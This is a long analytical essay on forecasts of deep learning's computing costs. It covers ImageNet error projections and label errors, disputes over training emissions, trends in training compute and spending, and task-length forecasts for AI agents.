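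| ImageNet, 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | 10²⁶ | $10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10³³ | $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO, 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | 10²³ | $10⁶ |
| MS COCO, 10% | 10⁵³ | $10³⁶ | 10³¹ | $10¹⁴ |
| SQuAD 1.1, 2% | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ | 10²⁹ | $10¹² |
| SQuAD 1.1, 1% | 10²⁷ | $10¹⁰ | 10³² | $10¹⁵ |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | 10⁵² | $10³⁵ | 10³⁹ | $10²² |
| CoNLL 2003, 1% | 10⁷⁰ | $10⁵³ | 10⁵⁰ | $10³³ |

The MS COCO rows are comparable across the two versions, but the SQuAD rows are not, because the 2022 version switched to the stricter exact-match score. On MS COCO, the projected cost of reaching a 30% error fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million in two years. Detectors had already improved far more than the 2020 projection implied. The best one in the 2020 collection had an error of 46.7%, and by 2022 a detector called DINO had reached 36.7%. (The 2022 projection table starts from 38.7%, apparently a slip.)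 Reaching 36.7% takes nearly 10²⁸ FLOP on the 2020 curve but about 3 × 10²² on the 2022 curve, well over 100,000 times less. A projection from an exponent near 50 can therefore fail completely within two years.

Gabriel Manso gave the forecast again in 2024, in a talk at the annual conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports that the yearly trend now pointed to an error rate of 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029. Manso applied the comparison with New York City's monthly emissions to the 3% model instead of the 5% model, citing estimates from 2022. The change follows from the revised curve, on which 3% takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to what the 2020 curve required for 5%.

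### Results up to 2026

No ImageNet model had an error rate as low as 5% in 2025. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a list of published results, dates CoCa's 91.0% accuracy to May 2022. It ranks later models below CoCa, including MAWS, with 90.1% in March 2023, and AIMv2, with 89.5% in November 2024. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a shorter list updated on 21 May 2026, still ranks CoCa first. The one higher published result is 92.4%, which Srivastava (2024) reports in *OmniVec* for a model trained on several kinds of data, including sound and video. OpenCodePapers lists its successor, OmniVec2, at only 89.3%. The lowest error rate is therefore 9.0%, or 7.6% if OmniVec's result is correct.

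Thompson and colleagues used the 2025 trend to show what continuing would cost, and they expected progress to slow if nobody found cheaper methods, so the missed date doesn't refute them. It also doesn't confirm that the cost of computing was what stopped people, because there are at least two other possible reasons. Researchers moved on to other benchmarks and more general models, and the ImageNet labels may leave little room for improvement.

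Two record-holders from the early part of the period give some evidence of how much computation a lower error rate required. OpenCodePapers lists hardware burdens that convert to about 5.2 × 10²² FLOP for Noisy Student and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP for the later Meta Pseudo Labels. Those totals equal six and eleven days on hardware rated at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which agrees with the durations Thompson and colleagues give. Noisy Student's error rate was 11.6% and Meta Pseudo Labels' was 9.8%. Under an exponent of 14, that improvement would have required more than ten times the computation, but it took less than twice as much.

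Two models with different methods can't establish an exponent, but they show how a projection can fail in practice, because the curve gives the average computing power needed for an improvement, while a research team that tries many ideas will publish the one that turned out to need little.

### How wrong labels limit the error rate

An image counts as an error whenever the model's answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 test images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, grouped related categories for them, and showed them suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

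Some of the labeling mistakes are obvious, such as an image labeled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Others take research to identify. The annotators changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake, after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Estimates of the share of bad labels vary with the method. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), raters for the relabelled version, ReaL, accepted none of the proposed categories for 6% of the test images. This method misses errors for which no model proposed the right answer. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier study that put the share at about 20%. Volkov and colleagues' 12% estimate also has weaknesses, since their annotators were not wildlife experts and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

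If 12% of the labels are wrong, a model that always named the right object would have an error rate of at least 12%. CoCa's error rate is 9%, so it must have reproduced the annotators' mistakes on at least 3% of the images. A model with an error rate of 5% would have to do so on at least 7%, and one with an error rate of 1% on at least 11%.

Models can do this to some extent because their training labels come from the same process and reflect the same habits. Results with the new labels support this explanation. Accuracy rises by at most 1.2 percentage points for models trained in the usual way on ImageNet, but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, probably because they had learned less about ImageNet's particular mistakes. The new scoring is also more lenient, since Volkov and colleagues accept any object that is in the picture.

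Some labels are impossible to learn. *Flaws of ImageNet* describes a study that found groups of duplicate images in which every copy had a different label. A model that gives the same answer for the same picture can be right about only one copy in each group.

Bad labels are also more common among the hard cases. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong, and half of it comes from ImageNet. Among the images that *Hard or Mislabeled?* could match with ReaL, the raters had accepted none of the proposed categories for 39%, compared with 6% for the whole test set. As error rates fall, cases like these make up more of the remaining errors.

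If anything, an error floor makes the projections too optimistic, because reaching a low error rate would take more computation than the fitted curve suggests. Suppose that 4 percentage points of error cannot be removed and that the exponent for the rest is 8. Around an error rate of 15%, the fitted exponent would be 8 × 15/11, or about 10.9, almost exactly the exponent from the 2022 regression. But going from 9% to 5% would mean cutting the removable error from 5 points to 1, which would take 5⁸, or about 390,000, times the computation, instead of the 567 times projected from the fitted curve. With a floor of 5 points or more, no amount of computation would be enough to reach 5%. An error rate of 1% on the original labels is not a sensible target, because a model would reach it mainly by copying mistakes in the labels.

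### Patterson and colleagues' objections

The carbon figures drew the most detailed criticism, largely from Google. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues open *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) by quoting the *IEEE Spectrum* passage about New York City as an example of a worrying extrapolation from faulty estimates. They claim that published estimates of this kind are 100 to 100,000 times too high.

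Patterson and colleagues mainly criticise the source of the conversion rates, the work of Strubell and colleagues, who had estimated the emissions from the architecture search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a translation model, at 284 metric tons. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, put them at 3.2 tons, 88 times less. They attribute a factor of about 5 to hardware and data centres, because Strubell and colleagues had assumed older graphics processors in an average American data centre. They attribute another factor of 18.7 to the search itself, which tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task rather than the full-size task that Strubell and colleagues had assumed.

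The factor of 100,000 comes from a second mistake. Some people who cited that estimate mistook the one-time cost of the search for the cost of training the finished model. Patterson and colleagues give the 2020 version of Thompson and colleagues' paper as an example, and they are right about its sentence that the Evolved Transformer "used more than 2 million GPU hours and cost millions of dollars to run". Training the medium-sized version took 120 hours of chip time, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about 120,000 times less than the estimate for the search.

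The 2022 version keeps the sentence, with a footnote defending the decision to count architecture search as part of training. That decision is defensible, but it doesn't address the finding that the search was much smaller than Strubell and colleagues had assumed. Google had published that correction more than a year earlier in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which recalculated the search from its actual records. The 2022 version does cite both of Google's papers in a different footnote, as having carbon estimates similar to its own new ones.

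It is a separate question whether these errors affect the ImageNet projection. That projection uses conversion rates, not the Evolved Transformer total, so neither the small stand-in task nor the confusion between search and training carries over to it. Only the factor of 5 for hardware and data centres could. The figures that Patterson and colleagues published in 2021 allow a direct check. Google's TPU v2 chip, which dates from 2017, has a rated speed of 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. With its share of the server it draws 229 watts, and the data centre adds 11%. A hardware burden of 10²⁸ FLOP then needs

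$$\frac{10^{28}}{4.6\times10^{13}\times 3600} \times 0.229 \times 1.11 \approx 1.5\times10^{10}\ \text{kilowatt-hours},$$

which is about what the whole of Google used in 2020. At the American average of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, this produces 6.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ pounds. Thompson and colleagues had projected 10¹⁰. With the much cleaner electricity that Google bought for its Iowa data centre, the total would be about a quarter of their figure. For this projection, then, the conversion from computation to carbon was sound to within a factor of a few, and the doubtful part was the 10²⁸ FLOP.

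### Savings in energy, carbon and computation

Patterson and colleagues have a better argument about the future. They list four ways to cut emissions:

- A more efficient model design reduces computation by a factor of about 5 to 10.
- Chips made for machine learning do 2 to 5 times as much work for each unit of energy as general-purpose processors.
- Cloud data centres waste less energy than the average company's own, which saves a factor of 1.4 to 2.
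- Choosing a location with clean electricity reduces emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

As an example, they follow one translation task from 2017 to 2021. They compare the original Transformer, run on a 2016 graphics processor in an average data centre, with Primer, a design of equal quality, run on Google's TPU v4 in a region with clean electricity. Energy use falls 83-fold and emissions 747-fold. They conclude that extrapolating from present efficiency is "fraught with peril".

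Little of that saving affects how much computation an improvement takes. Better chips contribute a factor of 13.7, the data centre 1.4, and Primer's faster training only 4.2, which multiply to give about 83. Cleaner electricity contributes the remaining factor of 9 that raises the total to 747, but it doesn't reduce computation or necessarily save money. All of these savings are for a fixed level of quality, whereas Thompson and colleagues were asking about the cost of a higher one.

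That objection doesn't apply to a second example, GLaM, a Google language model from 2021. GLaM did better than OpenAI's GPT-3, from 18 months earlier, while using 2.8 times less energy and producing about 14 times lower emissions. It uses only about 8% of its parameters for each token.

From these examples Patterson and colleagues predict that if everyone adopts the four practices, total emissions from training will level off and then shrink within the decade. They support this with Google's own records, in which machine learning took 10% to 15% of the company's energy in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But they acknowledge that Google's total energy use was growing, so at a constant share, machine learning's energy use was growing too. Two of the four savings are also available only once, because a company that has moved its training to an efficient data centre in a windy state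 can't make the same move again.

The figures for recent models suggest that the largest training runs have outgrown the savings, and that the condition for shrinkage has been hard to meet. GPT-3 took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours to train, going by the share of Microsoft's energy use that Patterson and colleagues report. Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the largest runs of 2026 at around that scale or above. At the efficiency that Patterson and colleagues give for the TPU v4, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100 gigawatt-hours, nearly 80 times as much as GPT-3. Even in a clean region, the emissions would be about 15 times GPT-3's. Newer chips will have reduced this, though probably not by a factor of 15. However, one training run doesn't show the total for the field, and the forecast has until the end of the decade.

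### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP now

The 2022 estimate of $1 billion for a 5% error rate was high even for its time. Patterson and colleagues' figure of $40 for 120 hours works out to 33 cents an hour for a TPU v2. At that price, a hardware burden of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million.

Newer chips reduce the price again. Nvidia's H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. Rents vary a good deal with the length of the contract and the state of the market, but the sum is easy to adjust:

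| Assumed rent per chip-hour | 10²⁶ FLOP at rated speed | 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $56 million | $140 million |
| $3 | $83 million | $210 million |
| $4 | $110 million | $280 million |

The middle column matches the study's projection, because hardware burden assumes that chips run at their rated speed. The last column applies when 10²⁶ operations must actually be completed. Most of the saving comes from the number format. In the 32-bit format, the H100 is about 15 times slower, which would bring the price back to near $1 billion.

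A large AI company could therefore afford to train the model with a 5% error rate in the 2022 projection. Such companies now routinely pay for training on that scale, but they spend the money on general-purpose models. So the price of computing alone can't explain why the ImageNet record has hardly moved since 2022.

### Cheaper methods or stagnation

Thompson and colleagues had some evidence for their warning that the field must find cheaper methods or stagnate, because costs were already affecting decisions. In *IEEE Spectrum* they report that DeepMind's researchers did not try several designs for one component of their StarCraft-playing system because training cost too much. OpenAI found a mistake in its work on GPT-3 but did not fix it for the same reason. A large European supermarket chain abandoned a system that predicted sales markedly better than its old one because executives thought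 it too expensive to train and run.

They then surveyed the possible remedies and found none of them sufficient:

- **Specialised hardware.** Google's chips did about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar in 2019 as in 2017. Thompson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from further specialisation, and see analog, optical and quantum computing as unproven alternatives.
- **Smaller networks.** Developers can remove unimportant connections from a trained network or store its numbers less precisely. The examples in the survey cut computation by factors of 2 and 8, mostly when running the model and not when training it.
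- **Automated design and reuse.** Architecture search finds efficient networks but takes a lot of computation itself. Reusing what a model has learned on one dataset works less well when the new data differ. In one study, performance fell by 45% when the objects appeared in unfamiliar poses and settings.
- **Other kinds of machine learning.** Methods that build in expert knowledge need far less computation but stop improving if the experts have missed something. The 2022 version cites a comparison on text classification in which simpler methods ran 23 times faster, with a 5% loss of performance.

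Thompson and colleagues didn't believe in 2022 that combining these gains would be enough, but their own coefficients suggest that it might be, given time. The error rate would fall from 9% to 5% in about nine years, or by about 2031, if methods kept improving at the rate in their 2022 regression, computing per dollar kept rising by a factor of 1.5 every two years, and spending on each model stayed the same. Progress would continue, but much more slowly than under the trend that pointed to 2025. This projection ignores the bad labels and assumes that methods would keep improving at the old rate even if budgets for experiments stopped growing.

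Thompson and colleagues undervalued two of the remedies they surveyed. They gave smaller networks too little weight, since running a widely used model costs more than training it. Manso said in 2024 that training makes up only about a tenth of the total cost. Reuse also worked better than Thompson and colleagues expected. They wrote in 2021 that its promise was "far from being realized", but by May 2022 CoCa, a general model of images and text that its developers had adapted to ImageNet, held the ImageNet record. A general model spreads its training cost over many tasks, which makes a very large bill easier to justify.

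In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), a website on AI research, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich agreed with the *IEEE Spectrum* article that brute force was reaching diminishing returns. But he said he would be amazed if anyone were still spending "this kind of money" in ten years, because a better theory would show how to remove the waste. Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University thought it far too early to predict a downturn. Dietterich also called the article "very misleading" for suggesting that nobody used specialised chips, but he had misread it. The article made that remark about analog, optical and quantum hardware, and described Google's chips as widely used.

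Half of that forecast period has passed, and spending has risen. Neither Dietterich nor Thompson and colleagues gave enough weight to the possibility that companies would find cheaper methods and still spend more. "Adapt or stagnate" is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any later improvement counts as adapting and almost any pause as stagnation. A testable forecast would specify an error rate, a date and a budget. The 2021 article came close for ImageNet, but its budget figure held up for less than a year.

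## Forecasting computing demand for newer systems

An exponent gives the extra computation that a better result takes. A forecast of how much computing people will actually buy also needs:

- a target, such as an error rate or a length of task, and a date for reaching it;
- a rate of algorithmic progress;
- a price of computation;
- an estimate of what somebody will pay for the result;
- an estimate of how much the finished model will run.

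The first three combine with the exponent in one formula. Suppose performance has to rise by a factor *m* in *T* years. Let *a* be the exponent with methods held fixed, *g* the yearly gain from better methods, and *h* the yearly gain in computation per dollar. Then

$$\text{spending on training rises by a factor of}\ \frac{m^{a}}{(g\,h)^{T}}.$$

The 2022 ImageNet regression that includes the year gives *a* = 15.5 and *g* = 2.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts the recent gain in AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. With these numbers, halving the error in five years takes about 120 times the spending. If methods improved 3-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, it would take 26 times the spending. Nobody knows *g* precisely enough to rule out either rate, so the spending estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of five, even if the exponent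 *a* is correct.

Whether the spending happens depends on willingness to pay, which a regression of error on computation doesn't include. Computation for using the model after training (inference) is also a separate quantity. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of running the model on it, so total inference computation overtakes training computation once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, which happens quickly for a popular model.

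### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Two of the original authors, Thompson and Manso, worked with Ge to look for the same dependence on computing outside the five deep learning benchmarks. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), they collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

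| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 51% |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30 °F less error | 73% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
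| Oil drilling at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

Except for protein folding, "computing power" here means the machine's speed rather than the total number of operations. Most of that computing power is used to play the game or make the forecast, so the study is largely about running these systems.

In each field, equal improvements required multiplying computing power by the same factor. The reason is clearest in chess, where a program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions,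 which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. Progress stayed fairly steady because computing power grew exponentially, with much of that growth coming from cheaper chips.

Thompson, Ge and Manso contrast this exponential pattern with the power law that economists usually assume. The contrast depends heavily on how playing strength is measured. Elo, the standard rating, is already logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player wins ten points for every one it loses, so a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies that ratio by four. Measured by the ratio, chess programs followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.7, and doubling the ratio took only about three times the computing power.

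The fits don't show which form is right either. Thompson, Ge and Manso also fitted power laws, and in Go the power law explained more of the variation (63% against 49%). For three-day temperature forecasts the two forms were almost tied, at 94% and 92%. Yet cutting the error from its 2017 level of 3.0 degrees to 1.5 would take about 300 million times the computing power under the power law and about 35,000 times under the other form. The ImageNet projections also depended heavily on which form was used.

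The "variation explained" is a poor guide to how much of the progress computing caused. As on ImageNet, a regression on computing alone also attributes the effect of better methods to computing. In chess, this leaves only 12% of the variation for everything else. That figure is hard to reconcile with an experiment that Thompson, Ge and Manso themselves cite, which suggests that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with vastly more hardware.

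They argue in defence that people in these fields already run controlled tests. The American weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. They add that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Both arguments support the claim that computing helps, but not a particular percentage. In the paper's conclusion, they are more careful and credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

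Two of the five fields have very little data. About 200 papers from protein-folding contests yielded usable computing figures for only five systems. The researchers planned to study four oil companies but could use only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate swung repeatedly between 0 and 100%. The BP result also excludes an underlying trend. With a fixed amount of computing, the drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. Even if the estimate is right, a gain of 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing can't continue for long, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

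The price of the computers running the leading chess programs rose until Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell, although the programs kept getting stronger. The exponent had not changed, but people no longer wanted to pay for the last few Elo points once Deep Blue had won.

### Trends in training computation

A simpler way to forecast demand is to ignore performance and extrapolate the growth in computation. The best-known early study of this kind is *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), *AI and Compute* used 15 systems and found that training computation doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. That is a factor of 11.5 a year, close to the tenfold growth in the 2020 ImageNet study.

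Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. They divided the history into three eras. Before about 2010, the computation used doubled every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These used about a hundred times as much computation as other models of the time, but the amount they used doubled only every ten months.

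| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | Amodei and Hernandez's, plus 7 | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
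| Epoch AI, leading language models | – | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The disagreement comes mostly from which systems each study includes. Growth looks explosive when a short series ends with a few giant models, and flat when the series begins with one. Lyzhov's result, which Sevilla and colleagues also summarise, illustrates the second case. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Separating large models from regular ones explains both results, though Sevilla and colleagues concede that they first chose the large models by intuition and are not confident in the distinction.

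Later training runs provide a check on these trends. AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2017. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's undated summary is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero gives 3.5 × 10³¹ FLOP for mid-2025, about 70,000 times the Grok 4 figure. The 9.9-month doubling gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too low by less than a factor of four. That is a good result for a trend fitted to 16 models, but it is partly luck, because AlphaGo Zero's training run was unusually large for its year.

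Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated the cost of the 3.4-month doubling trend to see when it would become unsustainable. According to Sevilla and colleagues, they concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty meant the pace could not last, and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right about that pace, but growth settled at a lower rate that was still very fast. Epoch AI earlier recommended using growth of four to five times a year as a baseline, and its November 2026 dashboard puts growth since 2020 at five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

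It is unclear whether the largest training runs have kept to that pace since Grok 4. Fivefold growth would have taken the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. The summary that still lists Grok 4 as the largest run also includes data from July 2026. Either nobody has trained a much larger model, developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell, or the summary is out of date. Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 training runs is consistent with the first two explanations.

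### Spending, chips and electricity

Growth in computation has to come from cheaper chips or more money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying this by the yearly gain of 1.49 from better chips gives 5.2, which matches the fivefold growth in computation. Money has therefore contributed far more than better chips. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had estimated that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They counted hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. Epoch AI's higher figure covers a later period and may partly reflect a different choice of models.

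Company budgets have grown at a similar rate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

These totals combine training with experiments and use, so they are not the price of a model, but they show how badly a forecaster could have misjudged willingness to pay. Anthropic now spends $1 billion on computing in about nine days, an amount that looked like a warning in 2022 as the projected cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet. Much of the money comes from customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105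 billion by August.

The power used for training has grown more slowly than computation. In Epoch AI's table of training runs, GPT-3 drew 4.8 megawatts in 2020, GPT-4 drew 19 in 2023, and Grok 3 drew about 110 in 2025. Grok 3 took about 1,100 times as much computation as GPT-3 but 23 times as much power, because its chips did more computation per watt and the run lasted longer. Most of the growth in power comes from using more chips, since each chip's draw rises by only a few percent a year. Epoch AI's *How much power will frontier AI training demand in 2030?* (2025) projects that the largest run will draw several gigawatts by the end of the decade.

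Physical limits constrain how fast training compute can grow, but a run much larger than Grok 4's is already possible. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, that many chips would complete about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times Grok 4's total. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $10 billion, as much as Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years.

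In the longer term, the largest training runs cannot keep growing faster than chip sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles every year. Developers can delay this limit by training for longer, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI nevertheless expects its trends to continue through 2030.

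Running models competes with training for chips, and counting FLOP understates how fast the capacity to run them is growing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit a running model more than arithmetic does. A forecast of demand for running models therefore can't simply use the measure of computation that suits training.

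### Across-model estimates for language models

In the original study, differences in efficiency between teams appear only as scatter around the fitted line. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used that variation in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzing about 100 public language models without training any of their own.

Their method has two stages. The models' scores on many benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers summarise most of what distinguishes one model from another. Within a family of models, such a number rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation *C*, but each family has its own line. A second curve converts capability into the score on a particular task. In simplified form, with one capability number *S* for a model from family *f*,

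$$S = a_f + b_f \log C, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(w S + v).$$

Here σ, the S-shaped function from Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet model, keeps every score between 0 and 1. The constants *w* and *v* are specific to the task, and $a_f$ and $b_f$ describe how efficiently the family turns computation into capability.

The S-shape explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.5 to the quantity inside σ, a model that starts with a score of 5% would rise to 19%, 51%, 83% and 96% over four such increases. The first two scores alone make the task look nearly hopeless. At the upper end, each tenfold increase shrinks the error by an almost constant factor, which is the power law of the ImageNet study. In this example, the computation needed grows as 1/error raised to a power of about 1.5.

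Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict several such jumps from small models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks with no agent tasks. The second kind of prediction doesn't require knowing how much computation the model used, which helps now that companies keep those figures secret.

The method predicts a model's score on a hard task from its capability, but forecasting computing demand also requires converting a future capability into an amount of computing. That conversion depends on $a_f$ and $b_f$, which are unknown for a family that nobody has built. Algorithmic progress is the change in those two numbers from one family to the next, so the forecaster still has to guess that change.

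### Task length if computing grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes that guess depend on computing power itself. It measures performance by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds on half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

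In their model the horizon *Y* depends on training computation *C* multiplied by an efficiency factor *A* for algorithms. Progress in algorithms in turn depends on *E*, the computation that researchers spend on experiments:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

A large β means that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. For growth to stay steady, that product can't change, so *A* has to grow λ/β times as fast as *E*. Faster growth in experiments thus means faster algorithmic progress. If companies also split their computing between training and experiments in constant proportions, and *F* is a power law, then

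$$\text{growth of horizon} = \text{constant} \times \text{growth of total research computing}.$$

If computing grew half as fast, the horizon would therefore also grow half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven. This addresses a weakness of the ImageNet projections, which assumed without explanation that innovation would keep pace with computation.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same method. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about a 10,000-fold range of computation, and it accounted for 90.6% of the variation within the series. The largest models fell below the line. One likely reason is that every Llama model trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Correcting for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula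 raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. The test is modest because most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks and METR measured the Llama models less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

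Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the doublings they require come after growth slows. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a target three doublings past the change arrives 21 months late, and a target six doublings past it arrives 42 months late.

Computing was still growing fast in late 2026, as the spending figures show, so the assumed slowdown has not yet been tested. The assumption that experiments need little besides computing is more doubtful. If AI systems took over much of the research and could make large gains from small experiments, algorithms might improve faster even as chip purchases slowed. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules this out. They also show that adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result if growth in their number slows along with growth in computing, which seems plausible when both depend on the same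 budget.

The returns to computing also look very different when measured by the horizon. OpenAI's total research computing and the horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, so each doubling of computing came with about one doubling of the horizon, including gains from better methods. If performance were measured by task length, the across-model exponent would be near 1, compared with 9 or 12 on ImageNet.

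### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

The dispute over what steep exponents mean is mainly about which scale to believe. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argued the pessimistic side in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He starts from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent of 20 means that halving the loss takes a million times the computation. Ord argues that in most of computer science, a method whose computing needs rose this steeply would count as a failure, whereas companies usually present such results as straight lines on logarithmic graphs and call them impressive.

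Ord's second example compares successive GPT models instead of using a formula. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each new model was clearly better, but people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources in any other part of life. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the computation needed by a constant factor but don't change how steeply it rises as performance improves.

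An exponent of 20 overstates the problem because it ignores irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for the reducible part is about 6.5. Ord cites the bend in their curve as evidence that scaling is "even worse" than a power law, but a floor under the loss would produce the same bend. The complaint is still valid, though weaker, because halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computation.

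Ord doesn't conclude that the spending is foolish, since a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A system able to do a large share of human work would justify almost any expense. The essay doesn't explain how a small technical gain could have such a large practical effect.

Sinha and colleagues describe one way in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Long tasks consist of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes *n* steps with probability $p^n$. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

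$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
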